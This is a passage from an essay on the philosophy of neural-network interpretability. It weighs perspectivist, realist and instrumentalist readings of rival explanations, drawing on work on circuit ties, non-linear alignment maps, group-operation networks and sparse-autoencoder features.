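Once Ana has stated her question and her measure of distance, the answer is a fact about where the network's decision changes. Räz considers this sort of dependence on context useful, even necessary. He objects to the more radical kind that Kitcher and Salmon found in van Fraassen's theory, in which the context also determines what counts as an answer.

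Relativity to a level is also fairly mild. At one level, an attention head in a language model attends to the token after an earlier "A". At the level below, the head multiplies the activations at the current position and at each earlier position by learned weights, and the results determine how much information it takes from each position. Both descriptions are correct, and the second explains how the head does what the first describes. However, a description may be false if someone reads it at the wrong level. For example, "GPT-2 small adds *x* and *y*" does not imply that any single neuron adds them.

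Relativity to an observer is more contentious. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each either on or off, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents the property that exactly one is on. A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with an extra layer can classify all four. Two researchers using these probes could therefore disagree about whether the layer represents the property, much as the person and the dog see different colours.

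But both researchers can agree that the larger probe can extract the property and the linear one cannot, and this is true regardless of the observer. The network's next layer is also limited in what it can extract, so a researcher who wants to know what that layer can use has good reason to choose a probe no more powerful than the layer. In this example, then, relativity to an observer reduces to relativity to a question about what a certain kind of decoder could extract.

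### Rival models of the atomic nucleus

Selective accounts are easy to reconcile when they describe different features of one thing, but harder when they are successful models that contradict each other. Models of the atomic nucleus are the standard example of such a conflict, and *Perspectival modeling* (Massimi, 2018) also discusses them.

| Model | What the nucleus is like | Where physicists use the model |
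|---|---|---|
| Liquid drop | A drop of incompressible fluid | The energy released in nuclear fission |
| Shell | Protons and neutrons in concentric shells, with "magic numbers" such as 2, 8, 20 and 28 | Differences between isotopes |
| Cluster | Protons and neutrons clustered in even and equal numbers | The formation of elements |
| Quark | A system of quarks | Particle physics |

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that physicists have more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object, but physicists know it is a quantum object, so the model is false however well it predicts. The shell model treats the nucleus as a quantum object but fails to predict some of what the liquid drop model predicts. Morrison concluded that physicists can judge each model only by its successful predictions, and that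 perspectivism about such cases "is simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

Chakravartty, by contrast, would push the perspectivist toward realism. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. In both cases it has the disposition to dissolve under the right conditions, so its solubility does not depend on perspective. Models that seem to conflict can all be true if they describe how one thing behaves under different conditions, and a realist can accept them all.

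Perspectivists therefore face a dilemma. If their perspectives reveal different dispositions of one thing, perspectivism is ordinary realism. If the perspectives conflict, at most one can be true, and the others are only useful.

Explanations of networks include both kinds. Suppose a network has two pathways, each of which can produce the right answer alone. Removing the first pathway doesn't change the answer, because the second compensates, so the first seems unimportant. Keeping only the first doesn't change the answer either, so the first seems fully responsible for it. These results describe two dispositions of one network, in which the first pathway is sufficient but not necessary. A linear surrogate for a non-linear network is more like the liquid drop model, because it is useful within a narrow range but false of the network. Researchers can often tell which kind of case they have,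 because further experiments on a network are easy to run.

### How perspectivists respond

Alexander Rueger replies that conflicting models attribute relational properties to their target, which it shows only in certain conditions. This removes the contradictions much as Chakravartty's dispositions do, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it leaves open whether anything in the resulting position is distinctively perspectival. Someone closer to Giere could instead deny that the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model. That blocks Morrison's argument but gives up much of realism, and it is not credible for a neural network, whose weights have definite values before anyone models them.

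Massimi rejects the dilemma's assumption that a model is valuable only if its parts map onto properties the target actually has. In her view, some models represent possibilities. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, use many incompatible models to work out which kinds of particle might exist and which they can rule out. Hypotheses about the network that adds three numbers play a similar role. Researchers needed to know what would follow if the state at L held *y* + *z*, even if it didn't, to find a swap that would rule this hypothesis out.

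This explains why scientists need incompatible models during a search, but not why physicists keep using the liquid drop model for a nucleus they already know exists. Massimi distinguished her exploratory models from models of known phenomena. In her book she gives models a wider role as "inferential blueprints", which scientists in different communities use to move from data to conclusions. *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, a review of the book, describes how she applies this idea to nuclear stability, where a model of the nucleus helps scientists use data about the distribution of isotopes to explain why some nuclei are stable and others are not. A blueprint can help people reach a true conclusion even if it simplifies or distorts, although an instrumentalist might say the same of any good tool.

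Mazviita Chirimuuta proposes touch instead of sight as a metaphor for scientific knowledge. People learn about an object through touch by pressing and moving it, so their knowledge results from an interaction and doesn't mirror the object. Critics reply that the metaphor fits astronomy poorly, because astronomers cannot handle stars. It fits interpretability better, because ablation and patching change the system under study. But the result of such an intervention is still a fact about how the network responds, which a realist can accept as describing another of the network's dispositions.

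Juha Saatsi, a realist, locates perspectives in explanation and understanding. As Massimi and McCoy summarise his view, an explanatory perspective may contain idealisations and even false assumptions about what exists, but it must also provide true answers about what would have happened if things had been different. This version is probably the most suitable for neural networks, because perspectives can reveal different dispositions of one thing and the facts themselves need not be perspectival. It still conflicts substantively with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the ideal explanation of a network is unique.

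### Against the One True Decomposition

Williams and colleagues deny that uniqueness. They point out that many researchers write as though it were established. One review of the field refers to "ground truth network features", and the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints". When two SAEs with different settings divide the same activations more or less finely, researchers who expect one true set of features see a defect. For a pluralist, both sets could be correct, as a national road map and a city street map can be. Williams and colleagues think philosophy can help researchers separate real empirical obstacles from problems that arise only from an assumption about explanation.

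Their main argument is that mechanisms often contain further mechanisms, and that none of these levels is more real than the others. They also recommend investigating in every direction, for instance by cataloguing a model's unexpected mistakes before looking for the components responsible.

The argument from levels supports only part of the perspectivalists' conclusion. Accounts of a firing neuron and of its ion channels fit together because one explains how the other happens, but two accounts at the same level may not fit together. In the earlier example, the network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, but the SAE learned nine entries, such as "red circle". Neither account describes a mechanism inside the other. If removing one direction affects red circles, red squares and red triangles alike, we can explain this with the six directions as a single effect on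 colour, but with the nine entries we have to record three effects. This is a reason to prefer the six directions that doesn't depend on levels.

Williams and colleagues could accept this reason, because they judge decompositions by their usefulness. But if one decomposition were the most useful for every purpose, it would be hard to say what more a realist could want from a true one. Pluralism is a more serious alternative to realism if different purposes favour different decompositions, for example if the best one for detecting deception is not the best one for controlling a model's tone. Whether this happens is an empirical question that the argument from levels does not answer.

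### Räz's two threats to objectivity

Räz also defends pluralism but wants to keep it from becoming arbitrary, so he classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. A saliency map uses the trained model to explain a single output. An account of why a network generalises explains its whole input-output function and may use both the model and its training procedure. Someone like Ana may not want the network's inner workings explained but may still need an explanation of her refusal that refers to them.

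He identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is that explanations depend on the subject, since an explanation succeeds only if people can grasp it, and people differ in what they can grasp. Science reduces this problem because a community decides by consensus what counts as graspable, though the community can disagree or be wrong.

The other threat is a lack of factivity. A complete history of Ana's refusal, with every weight and all the training data, would be true but far too large for her to grasp. An explanation she can follow has to leave things out or distort them, and every distortion makes it less true. Räz thinks neither threat is fully avoidable, because an explanation must be both factual and understandable to its audience, and these requirements are in tension.

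Explanations that cite mathematical results about networks can be inaccurate without anyone noticing. One early theorem states that a simple network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. The theorem is true, but the network may need an enormous number of parameters, and the proof does not find the weights by training. Citing the theorem therefore explains how a particular image classifier could work, but not how it does work. Räz asks researchers to at least label their idealisations, but adds that the labels often disappear when other people repeat the explanation.

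Under the perspectival view, correctness would mean nothing if the mood of the person asking could make an explanation correct. The view would become instrumentalism if an explanation could be false in any respect as long as people found it helpful. Räz hopes to find a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but he acknowledges nobody has identified them yet.

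### A mathematical formulation

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, state precisely what a request and its best answer might be. Their title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to specify what it estimates. On their definition, an interpretability task has three parts:

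- μ, a probability distribution over queries, which are questions about what the network does or would do under some intervention;
- *E*, the set of admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear probes;
- *D*, a measure of the error between an explanation's answer and the network's.

If *a*(*q*) is the network's true answer to a query *q*, and *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer implied by an explanation *e*, the expected error is

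*L*(*e*) = the average of *D*(*a*(*q*), *S*ₑ(*q*)) over queries *q* drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest *L*. A task is identifiable if there is only one such explanation, apart from symmetries that the researcher accepts in advance.

To illustrate the definition, suppose that the state at L in the network that adds three numbers holds *x* + *y*. Each query is about the network's output for (1, 2, 3) after that state is replaced with the one from (4, 5, 6) or (7, 5, 4). The true outputs are 12 and 15, respectively. The table gives the expected error of each hypothesis in three tasks, calculated from the outputs that the hypothesis implies.

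| What the state at L holds | First swap only, share of wrong answers | Both swaps equally often, share of wrong answers | Both swaps equally often, average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* + *z* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *y* + *z* | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *x* only | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| nothing the network uses | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |

The task is therefore identifiable only if μ includes the second swap. The other two parts of the task can also change the result. If the researcher had not thought of *x* + *y* or *x* + *z*, the best remaining hypothesis would be *y* + *z* if error were measured by the share of wrong answers, but *x* + *y* + *z* if it were measured by the average size of error. In both cases the lowest error, which Méloux and colleagues call the residual risk, would stay above zero. A high residual risk is a sign that *E* may contain no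 adequate explanation.

Méloux and colleagues write that there is "no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network", but that finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem" once a researcher has fixed μ, *E* and *D*. Their definition allows someone to choose a task that favours a preferred explanation. They ask only that researchers report their choice, so that readers can recognise a short list of candidates as an assumption.

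### Is the definition instrumental, perspectival or neutral?

Méloux and colleagues call their stance pragmatic and describe explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. But *L* only compares an explanation's answers with the network's, so if an explanation misdescribes the network, helping Ana does not improve its score. The decision-theoretic method in *Explanations are a Means to an End* would score it higher if it improved her decisions. Méloux and colleagues say their framework does not apply to studies of what people understand. Within the framework, a researcher's purposes affect the choice of task but not which explanation is best for that task.

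This arrangement fits the perspectival view closely. The distribution μ represents the question, *E* restricts the form and level of the answer, and *D* sets the standard of precision. How good an explanation is depends only on these choices and on the network.

A realist can accept the same definition and add that one task is privileged, perhaps the one that includes every possible intervention and tolerates no error. Méloux and colleagues say that their argument does not require rejecting realism, since a realist also needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. The definition is therefore neutral until they add the perspectival claim that no choice of μ, *E* and *D* is correct independently of the researcher's purpose.

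There is a good argument for that addition. A complete copy of the network would have no error on the realist's privileged task, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such a printout because it explains nothing. The realist therefore has to exclude it from *E* by requiring shorter explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest designing *E* around what people can simulate in their heads, which studies put at a handful of interacting parts. Nozick's Martians could simulate far more, so this restriction makes the best explanation depend on the observer after all.

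A realist could define the best explanation without mentioning people by using Dennett's measure, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to list its exceptions. The explanation with the lowest total would be best for anyone. But the total depends on how many queries the explanation has to cover. If a short explanation is even slightly inaccurate, its list of exceptions grows with the number of queries and eventually becomes longer than the file of weights. So unless some short explanation is exact, the weights themselves have the lowest total when every possible query must be covered, and a short explanation is best only for a smaller set of queries that someone has chosen.

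## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit or algorithm

Even after a researcher has chosen the queries, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, several explanations may do equally well. Some ties are trivial because the explanations differ only in wording, but others leave it unclear how the network reaches its outputs. Researchers have looked for ties in networks small enough that they could test every candidate, and have proved that ties are unavoidable with some kinds of test.

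### Ties that more data cannot break

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always imply different distributions of data. If we only weigh two parcels together, their individual weights are not identifiable. Repeating the measurement makes the total more precise, but it never reveals how much each parcel weighs. To find that out, we need either to make a new kind of observation, such as weighing one parcel alone, or to rule out most of the possible pairs of weights in advance, for example by learning that the parcels are identical.

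The same reasoning applies to explanations of a network. Let *a*(*q*) again be the network's true answer to a query *q*, and *S*ₑ(*q*) the answer implied by an explanation *e*. The explanations that make no errors form the set

*Z*(μ) = {*e* in *E* : *S*ₑ(*q*) = *a*(*q*) for every query *q* that μ can draw}.

If at least one candidate is perfect, the task is identifiable when *Z*(μ) has exactly one member, up to accepted symmetries. Adding queries can only remove explanations from this set, so a researcher cannot make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. Adding candidates to *E* can only enlarge the set.

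*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Underspecification occurs when the set of candidate explanations, *E*, is so large that several of them fit. It mainly affects heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders. For instance, researchers have altered images so that the heat map changed arbitrarily while the classifier's output stayed the same, which shows that the output does not determine the heat map. Overdetermination occurs when the network itself contains several causal paths, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits. Restricting *E* reduces underspecification, and richer interventions reduce overdetermination.

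### A network with two sufficient paths

The appendix to the same paper gives a very small example of overdetermination. A network's input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals *X*. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both nodes and neither. To get a circuit's predictions, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

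The usual test of a circuit is whether it reproduces the network's output on its own. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass for both inputs. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when *X* is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so neither simplicity nor any other standard that treats them alike can break the tie.

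Interventions on single nodes do distinguish between the circuits. The table, calculated from the paper's definitions, compares the network's outputs with those each circuit predicts.

| Intervention | Network | A alone | B alone | Both nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *X* | *X* | *X* | *X* |
| Set A to 0 | *X* | 0 (wrong if *X* = 1) | *X* | *X* |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | *X* (wrong if *X* = 0) | 1 |
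| Set B to 0 | *X* | *X* | 0 (wrong if *X* = 1) | *X* |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | *X* (wrong if *X* = 0) | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 0 is an ablation, which never changes the network's output because B compensates. Setting A to 1 while *X* is 0 is an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value A takes on the other input. This changes the output from 0 to 1, so A does influence it. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every row correctly, so the task is now identifiable.

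The example is easy because the researcher knows where the two paths are. In a large network, a second path may take over only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is an unsolved problem. The unique explanation also simplifies nothing, because it contains every internal node of the network. Anyone who wants a smaller circuit has to accept that there are two equally good candidates, and the paper recommends reporting that "either pathway suffices". A realist can accept that report as true of the network, but the example undermines the habit of calling the smallest sufficient set of components *the* circuit for a behaviour.

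### Searching small networks exhaustively

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained small networks on logical functions to find out how common ties are. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can try every circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies. One, called where-then-what, is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In the example network, 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with every neuron's activations. They found 45,543 assignments in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

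Researchers who follow the what-then-where strategy start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where interchange interventions match it. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the example network. The "not both" algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The "only one" algorithm checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

| Inputs | "Not both": at least one? Not both? | "Only one": only the first? Only the second? | Output |
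|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no, yes | no, no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes, yes | no, yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes, yes | yes, no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes, no | no, no | 0 |

The "not both" algorithm has the same intermediate state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas the "only one" algorithm has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they are different computations. Yet both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network's neurons.

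As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of tied explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow them to one. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four functions.

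The largest of these numbers are the least informative, because having many perfect circuits mainly shows that reproducing the output is an easy test to pass. The same method counts three perfect circuits in the network with nodes A and B, although a single sentence describes all of them. The two algorithms are better evidence that different explanations can be equally well supported, because both passed a causal test and their steps differ. But interchange intervention accuracy does not require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter form of causal abstraction, which does require this, might eliminate some of the rivals.

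Later work has looked for circuits that explain a language model's behavior equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of one task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's inputs, which suggests that a model may solve parts of a task in different ways. If so, the circuits are not competing explanations, because each explains different inputs.

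### Alignment maps that do the computing

The what-then-where strategy requires locating an algorithm's variables in the activations. If a variable has no neurons of its own, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two inputs, apply φ in reverse, and run the rest of the network on the resulting activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amounts to swapping along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

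In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every network aligns perfectly with every algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their two main assumptions, which they consider relatively weak, are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output, given the right activations.

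The network that adds three numbers shows how these assumptions lead to the result. Since (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) produce different activations, a complicated enough φ can recover all three numbers from either set. It can also calculate *x* + *y* and store it in one of the new numbers, even if the network never adds those two. After the swap, the output should be 12. Some activations make the later layers output 12, so researchers can build φ so that its inverse returns those activations. The swap then produces the predicted output, even though φ did the addition.

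Experiments had similar results. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights in a small equality task. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification, in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should continue with "Mary". Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The smallest trained models, which cannot do the task, also aligned with the algorithm.

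More swaps do not fix this underspecification, because a flexible enough map can satisfy them too. Allowing only linear maps prevents the problem but may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, such as days of the week arranged on a circle. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

A realist could apply the same rule as for probes and choose a map no more powerful than the next layer. This favours linear maps, because each layer starts by taking weighted sums. However, several layers together can read more than one layer can. Sutter and colleagues also found that perfect alignment required simpler maps as training progressed. If an algorithm needs a much simpler map in a trained network than in a random one, training is probably the reason. But the comparison doesn't show how simple a map must be before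 the algorithm counts as the network's own.

### Rival explanations of the same trained networks

The best-known dispute between published explanations concerns networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set whose members combine in pairs according to certain rules. The ways of rearranging five cards form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another is equivalent to doing a single rearrangement. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 ordered pairs. A network with one hidden layer receives a pair and learns to output the single equivalent rearrangement.

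Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and turns the product back into a rearrangement. The matrices belong to an irreducible representation, a way of writing a group's members as matrices that contains no smaller one. Dashiell Stander and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found instead that neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the second card to fourth place. When combining a pair gives a result outside a neuron's set, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers outside that set. *Evaluating Explanations* calls the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent.

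Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons. For example, networks that combine rearrangements of four cards learn the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. Chughtai's matrices are these rotations and reflections, and Stander's cosets group the ones that take a given corner to the same place. With five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

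Neither earlier account fully described how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team did not explain the multiplication step, and Stander's left many of the weights undetermined. Wu and colleagues proposed a formula for the whole computation and tested it with a compact proof, which uses an explanation to derive a guarantee about the network's accuracy.

1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
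2. For each pair, the program calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right about that pair.

Checking every pair directly gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee in less time. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five cards. Direct checking took 2.2 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were fully accurate. Checking with the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave a guarantee of nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks, but no guarantee for the rest. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from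 the earlier accounts alone.

The compact proofs revealed more than causal interventions had. Stander's team had tested the coset account with interventions and found results consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got similar results. They concluded that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. A failed proof is also weak evidence, because researchers have to translate an explanation into a program, and a poor translation can miss a good guarantee that the explanation would support.

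The two accounts therefore turned out to be incomplete descriptions that fit together, which supports a realist's decision to keep looking. But although all 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams had found, only 55 fitted the fuller explanation on inspection. Many of the others departed from it in identifiable ways, such as lacking some of the neurons that the formula requires. Networks trained on the same task evidently do not all compute the answer in the same way. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether networks discover the irreducible representations of any finite group. A proof that they do would not by itself explain how neurons combine those representations, which is where Wu's networks differed.

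### What each view makes of a tie

Realists can respond to a tie by looking for a better experiment, as Wu and colleagues did. If no experiment decides, they can turn to explanatory virtues, which *Evaluating Explanations* defines as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of these is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it. Another is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

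log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity. "The network adds the first two numbers, except on the inputs where this failed" does badly by this standard if each exception adds more complexity than accuracy.

The fuller account of the card-shuffling networks also explains a finding it was not designed to explain. Chughtai's team had noticed that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, but could not say why. On the new account, the common one requires at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

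But virtues such as simplicity cannot break every tie between explanations. No even-handed standard can choose between nodes A and B, and many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found were both perfect and minimal. Simplicity can also be measured in several ways, including by the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Whether simple explanations of networks are usually true depends on what training tends to produce. Researchers could test this on networks whose algorithms they wrote themselves, by checking how often the simpler of two tied explanations was correct.

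A perspectivist expects different questions to have different answers, but this does not explain the ties in the exhaustive searches, because Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour, the type of explanation and the standard of success the same and still found rivals. The perspectivist therefore has to say that the question was too vague, and that a more precise one would favour one explanation or show that both are correct. Both algorithms can be true of the network if, for example, they describe different neurons, but relativity to a question does not reconcile explanations that contradict each other about the same neurons.

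For an instrumentalist, a tie between explanations is harmless if they agree on everything that matters for the purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable if researchers state the purpose. But tied explanations may disagree about situations that nobody has tested. Suppose a company wants to remove a dangerous behaviour and believes that node A is the whole circuit. It deletes A, but the behaviour continues through node B. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) raises a similar concern about explanations that developers file with regulators. It varies seven defensible choices that analysts make when searching for a circuit, and finds that the evidence for a circuit does not hold up when these choices change. An explanation filed with a regulator would therefore partly reflect the analyst's choices.

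### When two explanations differ at all

Counting rival explanations requires a way to tell when two of them are the same. In another of the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, four formulas for "exclusive or" fitted the neurons. One was "not both, and at least one", and another was "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and the search located their parts in the same neurons. The only difference is that a neuron labelled "not both" under one formula is labelled "both" under the other, so different activations count as "yes". It is hard to see this as a disagreement about how the network works.

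Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle the two formulas are equivalent, since relabeling turns one into the other. The "not both" and "only one" algorithms are not equivalent, because a network could have a middle layer that records only whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, which isn't enough to determine which input was 1.

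They also devised a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what that interpretation is. They create variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the behaviour, then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear function can turn one into the other. The score is 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either network, and 0 if they are always closer to their own original.

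Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with each other. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01, so the test also detected broad similarities. On the task about John and Mary, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

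The test still faces some of the earlier difficulties. Researchers must find a circuit before they can alter what lies outside it, and several circuits may qualify in an overdetermined network. Measuring similarity with linear functions also relies on an assumption about how networks store information that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

The evidence is mixed on whether different circuits in language models work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs for a fixed task produced circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which varied the method of analysis, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. Both findings may be right, because changing the inputs may mostly select among redundant parts, while changing the method may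 alter what counts as part of a circuit.

The number of explanations also depends on how detailed they must be. An interpretation that specifies every weight fits only one network, while one that specifies only inputs and outputs fits every network that behaves the same way. Sun and Toneva argue that a useful notion of equivalence requires choosing a level of detail between these extremes, which is close to what perspectivists say about explanation in general. Nodes A and B implement the same algorithm, since each copies the input, but they are different components, and the company that deleted only A needed to know that.

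## Whether networks have one correct set of features

An engineer can delete a node because it is a definite component of the network. Features, meaning directions in the activations, are harder to identify, because an activation space contains infinitely many directions and researchers pick out a few thousand by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The plan to make AI safe with a catalogue of features assumes that there is one correct set. Researchers have tested this assumption by training many SAEs on the same network and comparing the features they learn.

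### Two dictionaries for the same points

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation is a point on a plane. Suppose also that the network only ever produces eight activations, which lie on a circle at the eight main compass points. A dictionary with the entries north, east, south and west reconstructs all eight exactly, and so does one with the entries north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west.

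| | Entries N, E, S, W | Entries NE, SE, SW, NW |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of north | 1 × N | 0.71 × NW + 0.71 × NE |
| Reconstruction of north-east | 0.71 × N + 0.71 × E | 1 × NE |
| Average number of entries used | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average sum of coefficients | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The two dictionaries score equally on everything that SAE training normally measures. More activations of the same kind would not separate them, but a different mixture would. If four-fifths of the activations lay due north, east, south or west, the first dictionary would need 1.2 entries on average and the second 1.8. But the choice of text would then determine which dictionary scored better, rather than how the network uses the activations. Later layers might use north and east separately or use only the angle, and the standard training objective does not depend on which they do.

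A dictionary with all eight directions would be sparser than either, because it would need only one entry per point. A researcher who uses a larger dictionary will therefore find different features in the same activations.

### What happens as dictionaries grow

An early example in language models came in 2023, when Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. A realist can accept it, since a broad category can have real subcategories.

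*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. It compares eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they copied entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an added entry improved the reconstruction, it had supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary was representing something twice, and they could replace the old counterparts with the new entry. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's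 error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice as much as the larger dictionary's error rose.

To test whether dictionary entries are indivisible, researchers trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary instead of on activations. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions from a set of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke up into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time.

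This is good evidence that the entries in large dictionaries are often compounds, but weaker evidence that the network lacks indivisible features, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Pressure towards sparsity can also combine simple features into compounds, as with the "red circle" entries discussed earlier. Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task.

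### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

When two SAEs differ in size, the researcher has asked for different numbers of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size the same and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that reconstruct them. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.

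Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries, and two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared entries were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

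The threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, slightly more than the angle between north and north-east. Entries counted as shared may therefore not be identical. A match at 0.7 is still far from chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

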